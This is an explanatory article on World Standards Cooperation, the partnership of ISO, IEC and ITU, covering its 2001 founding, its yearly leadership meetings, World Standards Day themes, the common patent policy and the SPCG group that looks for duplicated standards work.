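# World Standards Cooperation: how ISO, IEC and ITU founded and run their partnership

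## The three standards bodies and the founding of the partnership in 2001

World Standards Cooperation (WSC) is a partnership set up in 2001 by three organizations in Geneva that write international technical standards: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Their leaders normally meet under its name once a year to agree on joint activities and settle questions about how the three work together.

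### Voluntary standards and how they gain force

A technical standard fixes details such as the dimensions of a part, the steps of a test or the format of a signal, so that firms that have never dealt with each other can make compatible products. ISO's *The Environment and Standards* (2001) describes the output of all three bodies as "voluntary technical agreements". The fuller term is "voluntary consensus standard". "Voluntary" means that nobody has to follow the standard, and "consensus" means general agreement without sustained opposition from any important party. Consensus does not require unanimity, so a country can dislike a clause and still let the document pass.

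A standard binds people only once a contract or a law adopts it. One example in ISO's annual report (ISO, 2004) was ISO 4308-1, on choosing wire ropes for cranes, about ten million of which were in use by ISO's estimate. A port that writes this standard into a purchase order obliges the supplier to meet it. Governments do the same on a larger scale. ISO also had more than 350 standards for monitoring the quality of air, water and soil, among other things, and some of them served as the technical basis for environmental regulations.

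Trade law also encourages the use of international standards. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, covers the technical rules that governments impose on products. Where a relevant international standard exists, a government must base its rule on it, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's aim. A rule that follows the standard and pursues a legitimate aim, such as safety, is also presumed not to obstruct trade unnecessarily, though another country can try to rebut that presumption. A government can still depart from the standard, but it may then have to defend its choice. Standards committees consider the agreement important. For example, ISO/TC 154's *Plenary resolution*, from the ISO committee for business documents, cites it as recognizing international standards as the technical foundation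 of the global market.

The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count as international. Instead, the WTO committee that oversees it adopted six principles in 2000 for developing such standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. In ISO's *Annual Report 2001*, its president, Mario Cortopassi, said that ISO had shown the WTO that it applied all six. Other groups could also claim to meet the principles, so ISO, IEC and ITU had a common interest in 2001 in being seen as the bodies that did.

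### ISO, IEC and ITU

ISO goes back to a federation of national standards associations from the 1920s, which suspended its work in 1942. According to Wikipedia's *International Organization for Standardization*, delegates from 25 countries met in London in October 1946 and agreed to create a new body, which began operating in February 1947. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country. At the end of 2001 it had members from 141 countries, 92 of them with full voting rights. Another 37 could attend as observers, and 12 from very small economies paid a reduced fee to stay in touch. ISO works in nearly every field. ANSI, which represents the United States in ISO, lists agriculture, construction, medical devices, energy and services among others in *International Standards Organizations Issue Updated Guidelines for Common Patent Policy Implementation* (2015).

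The IEC is older than ISO and has a narrower scope, covering electrical and electronic technology. An electrical congress in St. Louis called for such a body in 1904, and the IEC started work in London in 1906. Its members are national committees, each of which brings together its country's electrical industry and other interested parties.

ISO and IEC adopt standards in much the same way, under joint rules called the ISO/IEC Directives. National bodies send experts to a technical committee. A proposal for new work becomes a committee draft, then an enquiry draft that goes to all national bodies for comment and vote, then a final draft. The final draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. According to the copy of the Directives from Metanorma, a publishing toolkit for standards, a national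 body that objects to a decision can appeal to the board that steers technical work.

ITU began in 1865, when twenty European states signed a telegraph convention in Paris. It is now a United Nations agency, and its members are states. Companies can join its sectors and do much of the drafting, but they do not govern the organization. Besides writing standards, ITU coordinates the shared use of radio frequencies and the assignment of satellite orbits, which neither ISO nor IEC has the power to do. ITU-T, the part of ITU that matters most for the WSC, writes telecommunication standards, which it calls Recommendations. It has two main routes for approving them. According to The IT Law Wiki, approval takes about eight weeks on average, or about nine months if a Recommendation might affect policy or regulation, because ITU then consults the world's governments.

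ISO and IEC are non-governmental organizations built on national bodies, while ITU is based on a treaty between states. The signatures on their joint message of September 2001 for World Standards Day, which the three celebrate each year, illustrate the difference. The presidents of ISO and IEC signed for their organizations. ISO's president, Cortopassi, was a Brazilian industrialist in textiles and synthetic fibres. The Secretary-General, whom member states elect, signed for ITU.

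The line between public and private bodies is not sharp. In 2001 ISO's members included private associations, such as Germany's DIN, and state offices, such as China's. A 1999 ISO announcement placed all three organizations halfway between the public and private sectors. Still, the difference means that the three have no common membership that could vote on anything. A country may be represented by a standards institute in ISO, an electrotechnical committee in IEC and a ministry in ITU, and these may have little contact with each other. The WSC saw this problem, and ITU's *Report of the 16th meeting of WSC (World Standards Cooperation)* (2017) records an agreement to send the national members a letter encouraging them to collaborate at home.

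### Why the fields overlapped, and what the three did about it before 2001

Dividing standards work into electricity, telecommunications and everything else worked well enough while their machines were separate, but it stopped working as computers became the equipment at both ends of the telephone line, and then inside the network as well. Compressed video, for example, is a computing matter when someone stores it on a disc and a telecommunication matter when someone sends it over a network, and people want compatible formats for both uses.

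In a resolution on collaborating with ISO and IEC, ITU gives as reasons the rising cost of developing standards and the need for specialists in both telecommunications and computer science. ITU invites ISO and IEC to look at ITU-T's study programme at an early stage, and ITU-T to look at theirs.

ISO and IEC were already cooperating more closely with each other, having merged their work on information technology in 1987 into one joint technical committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1. Its standards carry both organizations' names. *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026) reports more than 3,600 published standards, including the MPEG-4 family for coding audio and video. ITU is not a parent of the committee but cooperates with it under a written guide that both sides adopt. One edition of the guide was approved on 30 November 2001 (ITU, 2001), and ITU-T and JTC 1 still maintain a later one (ITU-T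 and ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2022).

Electronic commerce brought all three together more directly. In January 1992 the chief executives of ISO, IEC, ITU and the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) agreed to coordinate their standards work in that field, because they saw a risk that their approaches would diverge. IEC, ISO, ITU and UNECE's *The Memorandum of Understanding* records that ISO, IEC and UNECE signed the memorandum that followed. ITU signed only in March 2000, some eight years after its chief executive had agreed to coordinate.

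A looser arrangement, the Standards Actions in the Global Market Forum, dates from November 1999. ISO's *New standards' forum brings together UN, NGO's and private sector* announced it as a round table of eleven organizations: ISO, IEC and ITU-T, five United Nations bodies, and three groups representing business and the users of standards. ISO's Secretary-General, Lawrence Eicher, chaired the first meeting at ISO's offices. The forum was for discussing programmes candidly and avoiding wasteful duplication, and the announcement gives it no decision-making power.

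By 2000, ISO, IEC and ITU had a joint committee that included only two of them, a memorandum limited to electronic business, and a discussion forum in which they were a minority. None of these gave their leaders a permanent place to deal with each other across all their fields. The WSC did, whether or not its founders created it for that reason.

### What the record holds about the founding

The founding is hard to reconstruct. ITU's web page on the partnership, *World Standards Cooperation*, gives the year 2001 and the three founders, but no day, place or signatory. No founding agreement, joint announcement or council decision from that year has been found, nor has the name of whoever proposed the partnership.

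The founding of the partnership does not appear where one would expect it in ISO's documents from 2001. ISO's General Assembly, Council and Technical Management Board met in Sydney between 14 and 20 September. The accounts of those meetings in ISO's *TMB Communiqué No. 15* (2001) cover a new three-year strategy and a revised agreement with the European standards committee CEN, but not a partnership with IEC and ITU. The annual report for 2001 does not mention the WSC either. It does mention a conference on intelligent transport systems that ISO organized with IEC and ITU and that drew about 80 experts, so a lack of interest in joint work does not explain the omission.

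The ITU side is harder to check because ITU restricts several of the relevant papers to users with member accounts. These include ITU (2002), the report on ITU-T's activities in 2001, and ITU's *Report of the meeting of the Group on Cooperation and Coordination* (2002), which covers a meeting of 27 to 29 November 2001. Either report could well contain a decision about the WSC.

The earliest document known to carry the name is ITU's *Report on World Standards Cooperation Meeting, 27 April 2002* (2003), which ITU also restricts. The April 2002 meeting was probably the first. The WSC numbered its February 2017 meeting as the sixteenth, so if it had met once a year until then, its first meeting was in 2002. ITU's *Report of World Standards Cooperation meeting (Geneva, 19 February 2003)* (2003) is consistent with yearly meetings.

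Even then, the name spread slowly. In December 2002 the three organizations and UNECE wrote a joint paper, *International Standards for the Information Society*, for the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations conference. They signed it as four separate organizations and did not use the WSC's name. But when ISO described the same campaign in its annual report for 2003, it called IEC and ITU-T "its partners in the World Standards Cooperation".

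All this fits a modest beginning, perhaps an understanding among the chief executives late in 2001 that seemed too minor for a press release. This is a guess, because the three bodies may have signed an agreement without publishing it.

The WSC is not known to have replaced an earlier body. The two most obvious candidates carried on. JTC 1 still exists, and the signatories of the e-business memorandum were admitting new participants in November 2001 and held a signing ceremony in March 2002. It is unclear what became of the 1999 forum.

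The timing suggests that competition from industry consortia was one motive for the partnership. Much of the standards work in computing and networking had moved to these consortia, which companies could set up quickly and without national delegations. This gave ISO, IEC and ITU reason to present themselves as one system. In early December 2001 Houlin Zhao, then director of ITU-T's secretariat, held a two-day meeting in Geneva with two dozen representatives of such groups. ITU's *Informal Forum Summit* (2002) describes the meeting as an effort to learn about each other's work. However, no source from the time connects this competition to the WSC.

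### The stated purposes

According to ITU, the WSC exists to strengthen and advance its three members' voluntary consensus-based standards systems, to promote the adoption and use of international standards worldwide, and to resolve "any outstanding issues regarding cooperation in the technical work" of the three organizations. ITU also says the WSC will make sure they work transparently and avoid duplicating each other "as much as possible".

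The first two purposes are largely advocacy, where the members' interests align. Resolving technical issues can divide them, because one organization may lose a dispute over who should write a given standard. The leaders have not always agreed on how involved the WSC should be in this work. At the 2017 meeting, Chaesub Lee, who then headed ITU-T's secretariat, pointed to the many groups competing over cloud computing and machine intelligence and asked what role the WSC could play. Frans Vreeswijk, the IEC's General Secretary, replied that the WSC was about promotion and that each organization already had structures for technical coordination. The participants sided with Vreeswijk on that point, although ISO's acting Secretary-General reported that the ISO Council wanted new forms of cooperation.

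The WSC's role has since shifted somewhat toward technical coordination. In 2020 the leaders supported revised terms of reference for the WSC and recommended that these mention the Standardization Programme Coordination Group, which is drawn from the three members' technical boards and looks for overlaps. ITU's *External Cooperation* now lists a technical coordination mechanism among the WSC's activities.

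### Whether the WSC is an organization

Wikipedia's *World Standards Cooperation* classifies the WSC as an "NGO, supraorganization", but its opening sentence more accurately calls it an alliance.

"NGO" is the wrong term for the WSC because one of its three members is an intergovernmental agency. The WSC also does not appear to be a separate legal body that can hold property or hire people, as the term suggests. No charter or registration as such a body has been found, and the meeting reports suggest that none exists. The WSC secretary is an official of whichever member hosts the meeting. World Standards Cooperation (2018) lists an IEC employee in the role, World Standards Cooperation (2019) one from ISO, and ITU (2020) one from ITU. In 2020 every participant belonged to one of the three organizations or came as a guest. The agenda had no item for a WSC budget, and the leaders assigned each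 workshop to one member as "lead". The contact address on ITU's page about the WSC belongs to the director of ITU-T's secretariat.

The revision of the WSC's terms of reference is evidence against calling it a "supraorganization", which implies authority over its members. The leaders supported the changes in 2020 but noted that the relevant bodies of each organization still had to approve them. A body with authority over its members would not need their separate permission to change its own mandate. The letter to national members that the WSC agreed on in 2017 is a smaller example. It was to come from the three presidents, not from the WSC, and ITU then asked that the director of ITU-T's secretariat send it on ITU's behalf. Similarly, when ISO (2007) announced a common patent policy "under the banner" of the WSC, the three organizations had aligned their own policies.

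The WSC appears to have no legal personality, staff or funds of its own. None of these documents states this directly, so the conclusion rests on how the WSC operates. It has a name, a website and a numbered series of papers, but everything else appears to belong to ISO, IEC or ITU, including the power to carry out what their leaders agree.

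## Who sits in the partnership and how its yearly meeting works

The WSC has no staff of its own, so in practice it consists of the people who come to its yearly meeting. Between ten and twenty people, including guests, attended each year from 2018 to 2020, and the meeting reports name them.

### The seats

ISO and IEC send their most senior people. To all three meetings, each sent its president, its chief executive (the Secretary-General in ISO and the General Secretary in IEC) and the vice-president who chairs its technical board. ISO also sent its vice-president for policy. Past and incoming presidents often came too. In 2019, for example, the next presidents of both organizations attended a year before their first meeting in office.

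ITU's regular representative is the Director of the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB), ITU-T's secretariat. The chair of ITU-T's technical board, the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group (TSAG), also has a place. An official from ITU's radio sector, which writes its own technical recommendations, attended in 2018 and 2020.

Neither World Standards Cooperation (2018) nor World Standards Cooperation (2019) lists the ITU Secretary-General, who heads the whole agency, among the participants. The 2019 report also names the three ITU officials who sent apologies, and he is not one of them, so apparently he was not expected. World Standards Cooperation (2020) records that Houlin Zhao, then Secretary-General, attended the next year and welcomed the participants to ITU, but that the TSB Director, Chaesub Lee, chaired the meeting.

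| Meeting | Host | Chair | Participants from ITU | Guest speaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 February 2018 | IEC | James Shannon, IEC President | TSB Director and his deputy (both online), TSAG chair, a radio official | Alan Wolff, World Trade Organization |
| 22 February 2019 | ISO | John Walter, ISO President | Deputy to the TSB Director | Arancha González, International Trade Centre |
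| 21 February 2020 | ITU | Chaesub Lee, TSB Director | Secretary-General, TSB Director, two other officials | Bernardo Mariano, World Health Organization |

The heads of ISO and IEC take part in the WSC's yearly meeting, but ITU is normally represented by the head of ITU-T's bureau, one of three in the agency. This makes sense, because ITU-T's work is the most similar to that of ISO and IEC. However, that person does not run ITU and is not in charge of its radio or development work. The common claim that the "heads" of the three organizations run the WSC is therefore only partly right. Digital Watch's *International Standards* transcribes a 2024 session in which a moderator made a version of this claim, introducing the "executive heads" of IEC, ISO and ITU under the WSC's name.

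### The complaint about ITU's attendance

In 2019 ITU's only participant was Reinhard Scholl, Lee's deputy. It was the second year in a row that Lee had not attended in person. Near the end of the meeting Walter, who was chairing, said he regretted that more ITU colleagues had not come, and that the WSC's success depended on commitment from "the highest levels of the organizations". Shannon said he was disappointed too.

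Scholl replied that a family matter had kept Lee away and that both Lee and ITU remained committed to the WSC. He thought Lee was leading the effort to get the three organizations to cooperate in practical ways. The radio officials were busy with a simultaneous preparatory meeting for that year's World Radiocommunication Conference. Bruce Gracie, the TSAG chair, had no other meeting in Europe, so he found it hard to justify the trip from overseas.

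All of these explanations are plausible. The first two may have been just bad luck with the date, but Gracie's suggests that a two-hour WSC meeting was not worth the journey by itself. ITU's stronger attendance in 2020 is weak evidence that the complaint worked, because ITU hosted that year. Gracie and the director of the Radiocommunication Bureau sent apologies again.

### The yearly cycle

The three bodies take turns hosting the meeting, and the host also provides the chair. ITU hosted in 2017, IEC in 2018, ISO in 2019 and ITU again in 2020. Participants in the 2020 meeting chose IEC to host in 2021 and ISO in 2022. Those meetings took place online on the planned dates, according to the entries for their reports in ITU's document register, ITU (2021) and ITU (2022). The entry for the next report, ITU (2023), lists the 24 February 2023 meeting in Geneva, and a photo caption on ITU's page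 about the WSC gives the venue as ITU's headquarters. The rotation therefore seems to have held for at least seven years.

If the hosting rotation has continued, IEC hosted the yearly meeting in 2024, ISO in 2025 and ITU in 2026, but no reports of those meetings have been found. The partnership was still active in 2025. The Japanese Standards Association's account of an ISO governance meeting that year mentions a presentation of the WSC's report on 2024.

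Most agenda items have a numbered paper. In 2018 these ran from WSC 170, the draft agenda, to WSC 178, on the date of the next meeting. The meeting report became WSC 179. In each of the three years, the chair opened the substantive part of the meeting by inviting a guest from another international organization to speak.

The guests can influence the partnership's plans. Wolff, a deputy director-general of the WTO, told the 2018 meeting that contradictory standards could become "insurmountable walls" to trade. He had just bought a BMW in Switzerland and learned that he could not register it in the United States. He also asked the three organizations to defend the trading system in public. Later in the meeting, the participants agreed to work together as proponents of globalization and told the three chief executives to propose an activity. Piet-Hein Daverveldt, an ISO vice-president, recommended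 also inviting critics of the trading system, such as the economist Dani Rodrik. The next year's guest, González, spoke about small firms and women in standards work, and the participants considered adding both topics to their plans.

After the guest, the meeting turns to workshops, the theme for World Standards Day and a three-year rolling plan. The plan is a table of joint activities that the participants revise each year. In 2018 it covered World Standards Day, academia, relations with the WTO, conformity assessment (checking that products meet standards), promotion, intellectual property, and the use of international standards in trade agreements. In 2020 Sergio Mujica, ISO's Secretary-General, pointed out that the plan omitted an event ISO was leading, and ITU had to add it.

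The participants also review the previous year's activities and set the next meeting dates. In 2020 they drew four lessons, including that the WSC needed a sense of urgency and a more concrete agenda.

Many items in the meeting reports end with a statement that the WSC "noted" an update. When work is required, the report may record an action and name who is responsible. The 2018 report lists five actions. Two went to the three chief executives jointly, including the proposal on trade, and two went to ITU. The fifth went to the WSC secretary, who was to add whatever the chief executives came up with to the rolling plan. The 2019 report has no list of actions, and the 2020 report has two small ones, including the correction to the plan.

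### What happens to a decision afterwards

The WSC has had trouble carrying out some of its decisions. In 2017 the participants agreed to produce a white paper on the role of international standards in the modern economy. At the 2018 meeting Shannon said the three organizations had been discussing which of them would lead it. Mujica said ISO would be happy to, as long as the delivery date was flexible, and that the paper would probably be delivered in 2019, which the WSC noted.

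The white paper was not on the 2019 agenda, and the 2020 report does not mention it. No published version has been found. It may have come out under another title, but it seems more likely that the project lapsed. In 2019 Scott Steedman, ISO's vice-president for policy, complained that nobody had taken a broad enough view of how to measure the value of standards. Mujica replied that some national studies existed but no comprehensive international one. The white paper was on nearly the same subject, but the report does not record anyone bringing it up. The participants proposed to consider setting up a task group.

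A workshop for trade negotiators in the Asia-Pacific region also did not take place, IEC's Frans Vreeswijk reported in 2019. IEC had planned to hold it alongside the August 2018 meetings of APEC, the region's economic forum, but expected to learn the exact date only about two months ahead. ITU called this unacceptable and would not commit until it knew the date.

The third idea got further. In 2019 ITU offered to ask its contacts in Saudi Arabia about a side event at the following year's G20 meetings there. By February 2020 there were two plans: a one-day event on trade that ISO would lead in June, and an ITU session at a ministers' meeting in July. ITU later announced a virtual event for 4 November 2020 as part of the G20 summit. It isn't clear whether this grew out of either plan.

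Nothing in the reports suggests that the WSC can make a member carry out a task. The chair changes every year, and the white paper shows how easily a project can drop off the agenda without anyone formally cancelling it.

### What the meeting cannot decide

The WSC's members, not the WSC itself, approve standards, each through its own committees and voting rules. None of the three meetings had a draft standard on its agenda. The 2020 meeting took place early in the coronavirus outbreak, and IEC's president, Yinbiao Shu, joined remotely and called on the organizations to work closely together on standards to combat it. Mariano of the World Health Organization (WHO) attended, and the participants discussed how to respond quickly. Mujica reminded WHO that it could use the network of technical committees, and Philippe Metzger, IEC's new General Secretary, invited it to consider how to start cooperating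 with the three organizations. The report records no action on the subject, and WHO would still have had to go to the members' committees to get a standard written.

Disagreements over technical work also have a route outside the meeting. ITU sets out four levels, and an issue moves up only if the level below has not settled it:

1. The officers of the technical committees or study groups concerned.
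2. The secretaries of the ISO and IEC technical boards, and the head of the relevant study group department in ITU.
3. The chairs of the technical boards or, for radio matters, of ITU's radio advisory group.
4. The chief executives of ISO and IEC, and the director of the ITU bureau concerned.

Only the organizations involved in a problem take part in the procedure, so ISO and ITU can settle one without IEC. The WSC meeting is not one of the procedure's levels, although many of the people at the top two levels also attend it. The ITU Secretary-General has no role in the procedure, which is further evidence that ITU leaves this cooperation to its bureau directors.

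ITU's main text on collaboration with ISO and IEC is *Resolution 7* (2024), which mentions the WSC by name only in its preamble, as an existing framework for cooperation. The resolution dates from 1984, and the assembly that sets ITU-T's programme last revised it in New Delhi in October 2024. After the preamble, it assigns duties, mostly to the TSB Director, who must report regularly to TSAG on collaboration with ISO and IEC and keep the list of joint priorities up to date. The chairs of ITU-T's study groups must take related ISO and IEC work into account and keep jointly written specifications aligned. The section on duties does name the Standardization Programme Coordination Group, as one of the channels to keep using.

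The resolution also acknowledges that the three organizations' different timetables and document-sharing rules are practical obstacles. The assembly invites governments to coordinate their national activities across all three organizations. The WSC's 2017 letter to national members addressed much the same problem.

The TSB Director therefore answers to TSAG and the assembly, not to the WSC. TSAG receives the WSC's reports, but the report of the February 2020 meeting went to TSAG's September session for information only. ITU's *Agenda, document allocation and work plan* (2026) for TSAG's January 2026 meeting lists reports on the coordination group and on JTC 1, but none on a WSC meeting. This doesn't show that the WSC has stopped meeting, because TSAG had last met in May 2025, and a WSC meeting in the usual month would have taken place before then.

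### The current leaders

ISO and IEC appoint their chief executives, while ITU's member states elect both the Secretary-General and the TSB Director, in separate votes.

Mujica has led ISO's secretariat since 2017. He is a Chilean lawyer with a master's degree in international law, according to the speaker biographies in ITU's *International Standards*. He attended all three meetings and was one of the most active participants. In 2020 he presented three proposals for closer cooperation, which the WSC approved for further work before the next meeting.

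Metzger has been IEC's chief executive since February 2020 and attended his first WSC meeting that month, alongside his predecessor, Vreeswijk. No announcement of a successor to Mujica or Metzger has been found.

Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, is the ITU Secretary-General. She was director of ITU's Development Bureau when member states first elected her in 2022. They re-elected her at their conference in Doha for another four years, as Gulf Times' *ITU Secretary-General reelected for second term* (2026) reported on 12 November. She ran unopposed and received 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. If she has followed Zhao's example, she takes part in the WSC's meetings occasionally.

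Seizo Onoe of Japan, the TSB Director, is more closely involved. Member states re-elected him on 13 November 2026, also without an opponent. His second term runs from January 2027 to December 2030, according to the Japanese news report *ITU電気通信標準化局長に尾上誠蔵氏が再選 2030年末まで2期目* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If the rotation holds, ITU will next host in 2029, with Onoe as chair.

The same elections chose Eric Fournier of France to head the Radiocommunication Bureau, whose director or staff may also attend. ITU elections can be more political than an appointment by ISO or IEC. In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026), a former US official describes past contests at ITU that set the United States and its allies against Russia and China over how far governments should control the internet. She thinks those disputes are fading.

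The presidents are harder to confirm. Jo Cops was IEC's president in December 2025, when ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) quoted him. Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* lists Sung Hwan Cho as ISO's president but does not show who held the post in 2026. Presidents change every few years, so either man may since have left office, though the sources consulted name no successor to either. Among the vice-presidents, Ruggero Lensi should take over Javier García's seat in the WSC in 2027, since the Japanese Standards Association lists García as chair of ISO's technical board until the end of 2026 and Lensi from 2027.

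## Joint work before AI: World Standards Day, patents and avoiding duplicate standards

The WSC's best-known activity is World Standards Day, which is about thirty years older than the WSC. Standards bodies celebrate it on 14 October because the delegates who decided to create ISO first met in London on that day in 1946. According to Colorado State University's *World Standards Day*, a catalogue of stamps and other postal items, the first celebration took place in 1970 at the prompting of an ISO president. Egypt issued a stamp for it that year. ISO called the 2001 celebration the 32nd, which is consistent with a 1970 start.

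ITU was already taking part in World Standards Day before 2001. In 1998 the heads of ISO, IEC and ITU wrote a joint message for the day, which the Japanese website nippon.zaidan.info quotes. They asked readers to imagine a bank card too big for the cash machine. The WSC therefore took over an existing joint campaign.

### How the leaders choose a theme

The Colorado catalogue lists a theme for every year since 1986. Early themes included lighting (1988) and safety at work (1991). The 2003 theme, the global information society, matched the three organizations' campaign for the United Nations summit on that subject.

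ITU proposed video standards as the theme for World Standards Day 2019. The theme suited all three organizations because experts from ITU-T and JTC 1 had developed the main video coding standards together. At the 2018 meeting, the leaders accepted the idea but wanted the wording to emphasize interoperability more, and World Standards Cooperation lists the rewording as a task for ITU. ISO's president, John Walter, suggested that the members brainstorm future themes together instead of having one organization propose a theme. The leaders asked the three chief executives to work out a process.

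By the next meeting, the communications teams of the three organizations had agreed on a shortlist for 2020: "Standards enable global trade", "Standards protect the planet" and "Standards defend against disasters". The leaders chose the second, according to World Standards Cooperation. The campaign reworded it slightly as "Protecting the Planet with Standards" and included a poster competition. According to ANSI's *World Standards Cooperation Names Winning Poster Design* (2020), the competition drew more than 400 entries, and a design by Jyoti Bisht of India won the public vote.

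Since 2021 the themes have formed a series called "Shared vision for a better world", about the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that United Nations members set for 2030. The 2023 campaign was about SDG 3, on health, according to JTC 1's *Announcing 2026 World Standards Day*, and the 2024 one about climate change. For 2025, *World Standards Day 2025* (2025), from Estonia's standards body, EVS, gives SDG 17, on partnerships, which fits the series. The Colorado catalogue instead lists "Innovating for a sustainable future" for that year, probably in error. The 2026 theme was SDG 7, affordable and clean energy, according to the official World Standards Day website.

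The joint message for the series, in ISO's *World Standards Day*, carries the names of the IEC and ISO presidents and of Seizo Onoe, the director of ITU's TSB. In 2001, the message carried the name of ITU's Secretary-General instead of the TSB Director's.

The WSC chose the themes for 2019 and 2020, while the secretariats ran the campaigns and took turns leading them. National bodies and committees hold their own events and don't have to follow the theme or even the date. ANSI, for example, scheduled the 2021 celebration in the United States for 28 October, and JTC 1's 2025 event was about privacy and AI. It is unclear whether these campaigns and events get more people to use standards. At the 2018 meeting Chaesub Lee, then TSB Director, promised to evaluate that year's video contest before repeating it. ITU planned another for 2019, but the next meeting's report contains no results from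 the first.

### Academic days and trade workshops

The WSC's other promotional events were smaller, and some leaders doubted they were needed. When James Shannon asked participants at the 2018 meeting to suggest workshops for the next year, they discussed whether the WSC should do anything beyond World Standards Day.

ISO led the academic days, which followed the yearly workshop of ICES, a network for teaching about standardization. The 2018 academic day, planned for 5 July in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, was about using technology in that teaching. ISO planned the next for 11 October 2019. Discussion of this event led to the idea of a task group on the value of standards. Scott Steedman thought the academic day might need a new purpose because it wasn't focused on future challenges. He wanted a world research programme that also covered social and environmental value, which is harder to measure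 than trade. Sauw Kook Choy, who chaired ISO's technical board, suggested publishing any resulting data in the World Economic Forum's competitiveness report, where more people would see it.

ISO also hoped to hold an academic round table in China in autumn 2018 to work on ways to measure how standards affect economic and social development. Steedman asked for something similar five months later, but neither he nor the others appear to have mentioned the round table, and it's unclear whether it took place.

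After IEC's workshop for Asia-Pacific trade negotiators did not take place, the chief executives looked for another occasion but had not found one by February 2019. These events were WSC activities in name, but each depended on one secretariat to organize it.

### The common patent policy

A standard can require technology that somebody has patented. If a video format includes a compression method patented by one firm, every company that makes compatible players needs that firm's permission. While the committee is still drafting the standard, it can switch to another method, so the firm has little power over the price. Once manufacturers have built their products around the standard, switching is expensive, and the firm can ask for much more or refuse to license the patent.

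ISO, IEC and ITU adopted a common patent policy in 2007 to deal with this. ANSI describes its approach as early disclosure: participants should identify patents that may matter to a draft while the committee can still change it. The patent holder then fills in a joint declaration form, choosing one of three options:

- to license the patent free of charge to anyone, on terms that are otherwise reasonable and non-discriminatory
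- to license it to anyone on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, which usually means for a fee
- to do neither

If the holder refuses both kinds of licence, the standard must not contain anything that depends on the patent. The committee has to find another method, drop the feature or abandon the project. A refusal can harm everyone involved, but it does much less harm during drafting than after publication.

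The policy leaves a lot to the companies. The three organizations do not check whether a patent is valid or whether the standard needs it, and they don't define a reasonable fee or take part in the negotiations. A patent holder that doesn't help draft the standard may also say nothing about its patent until products are on sale.

In 2015, the three organizations updated their joint guidelines for applying the patent policy to make them clearer. They updated them again in 2018 and 2022. Each organization keeps its own online database of patent information.

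ANSI fairly credits the policy to "the WSC organizations", since the three organizations adopted it under the WSC name and administer it. Their leaders may also have agreed through the WSC to align their rules, but no report of a WSC meeting from that period is available to confirm this. The leaders made no decision about patents at their 2018 meeting.

### The Standardization Programme Coordination Group

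The Standardization Programme Coordination Group (SPCG), which looks for overlaps, grew out of a joint task force on collaboration. The three technical boards created the SPCG, and it began work in 2019. Each board can send up to five members, and the boards' secretaries also belong.

The SPCG mainly reviews proposals for new fields of work, such as a new ISO committee or ITU-T focus group. Staff tell the group about a proposal, and its members say whether more than one organization has an interest in the subject. If they agree that more than one does, they have two weeks to write a recommendation, which might be to set up a joint working group or divide the work between committees. The recommendation goes to all three boards. The board responsible for the proposal then decides and must tell the SPCG the outcome.

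The group has no power beyond this. In its terms of reference, ITU specifies that "the dictionary definition of 'recommendation' applies", presumably because a Recommendation in ITU-T is a standard. The group's presentation for a 2023 webinar, SPCG (2023), says that some duplication may be appropriate if the organizations plan it and the requirements do not conflict.

ITU's *Report on SPCG’s activities* (2022) and the group's later annual report, ITU (2025), give running totals:

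| Total since 2019 | January 2022 | January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposals reviewed | 39 | 79 |
| Of interest to more than one organization | 22 | 53 |
| Recommendations written | 9 | 39 |
| Recommendations that a board took up | not given | 22 |

The SPCG became much more active, writing nine recommendations on its first 39 proposals and 30 on the next 40. The boards took up just over half of its recommendations. ITU explains the rest by saying that some proposals do not go ahead, or that a board puts them on hold or moves them into an existing group. This is reasonable, but the annual report doesn't separate these cases from ones where a board ignored the advice. The numbers also don't show how much duplicate work the group prevented.

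The latest annual report covers eleven proposals. The SPCG found no related work in the other organizations for four of them, including one on express delivery and one on Ayurveda and yoga. For an ISO proposal on ports and terminals, it identified four IEC committees that ISO should consider working with. For one on digital marketing, it found that IEC and ITU-T both had an interest but had not yet worked out where they could collaborate.

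The SPCG counts among its successes a joint ISO and IEC committee on quantum technologies, which national members had yet to vote on in mid-2023. The committee is now JTC 3, and nine of its projects entered ISO's work programme on a single day in July 2026. ITU-T kept its own group on quantum key distribution, with a promise of collaboration. ISO and IEC also formed a joint group on the metaverse, and ITU-T cooperated from a separate one. The SPCG may have helped in both cases, but ISO and IEC had been merging committees since 1987.

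In October 2021 the chair of SG20, ITU-T's study group on smart cities, complained that the SPCG had mapped existing work without showing the map to ITU-T's study groups, and that its recommendations lacked background on ITU's work. The chair also thought that ISO and IEC dominated the discussions. The SPCG's leaders replied that it was "only a consultative body" and that ITU-T could fill its vacant fifth seat. ITU-T's representatives agreed to consult the study groups much more.

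The terms of reference set a two-year term for the SPCG's chair and require the next chair to come from a different organization. When Amanda Richardson, from ISO's board, was staying on for a second term, the SG20 chair warned that ITU might have to wait eight years for its turn, with ISO and IEC taking four each. The SPCG's leaders called the extension exceptional and said that nobody else had wanted the job. Christian Gabriel, from IEC's board, took over in 2023. By November 2024 Thomas Korssell, also from IEC's board, was chair, and the group re-elected him for two more years. This gives ISO and IEC about four years each, as the SG20 chair had warned.

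The SPCG reports to the technical boards but also works for the WSC, which gave it tasks in a work programme in March 2021. The WSC discussed the SPCG's draft response to a United Nations report on 28 November 2024, which shows that the leaders no longer meet only in February.

### A new proposal in the shared lists

Most new standards come from existing committees, so the SPCG is unlikely to review them individually. Instead, ISO's secretariat sends colleagues links to new work in ISO, IEC and ITU so that they can spot related projects.

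The July 2026 lists (ISO, 2026) include a new work item proposal (NP) from JTC 1's security subcommittee, SC 27, for a smart-city cybersecurity framework, ISO/IEC NP 25548. The proposal went out for a vote on 21 July, with a deadline of 13 October. The subcommittee's national members had to decide whether to start the work, and enough of them had to offer experts. If they approved it, the project would enter the work programme on a 36-month schedule.

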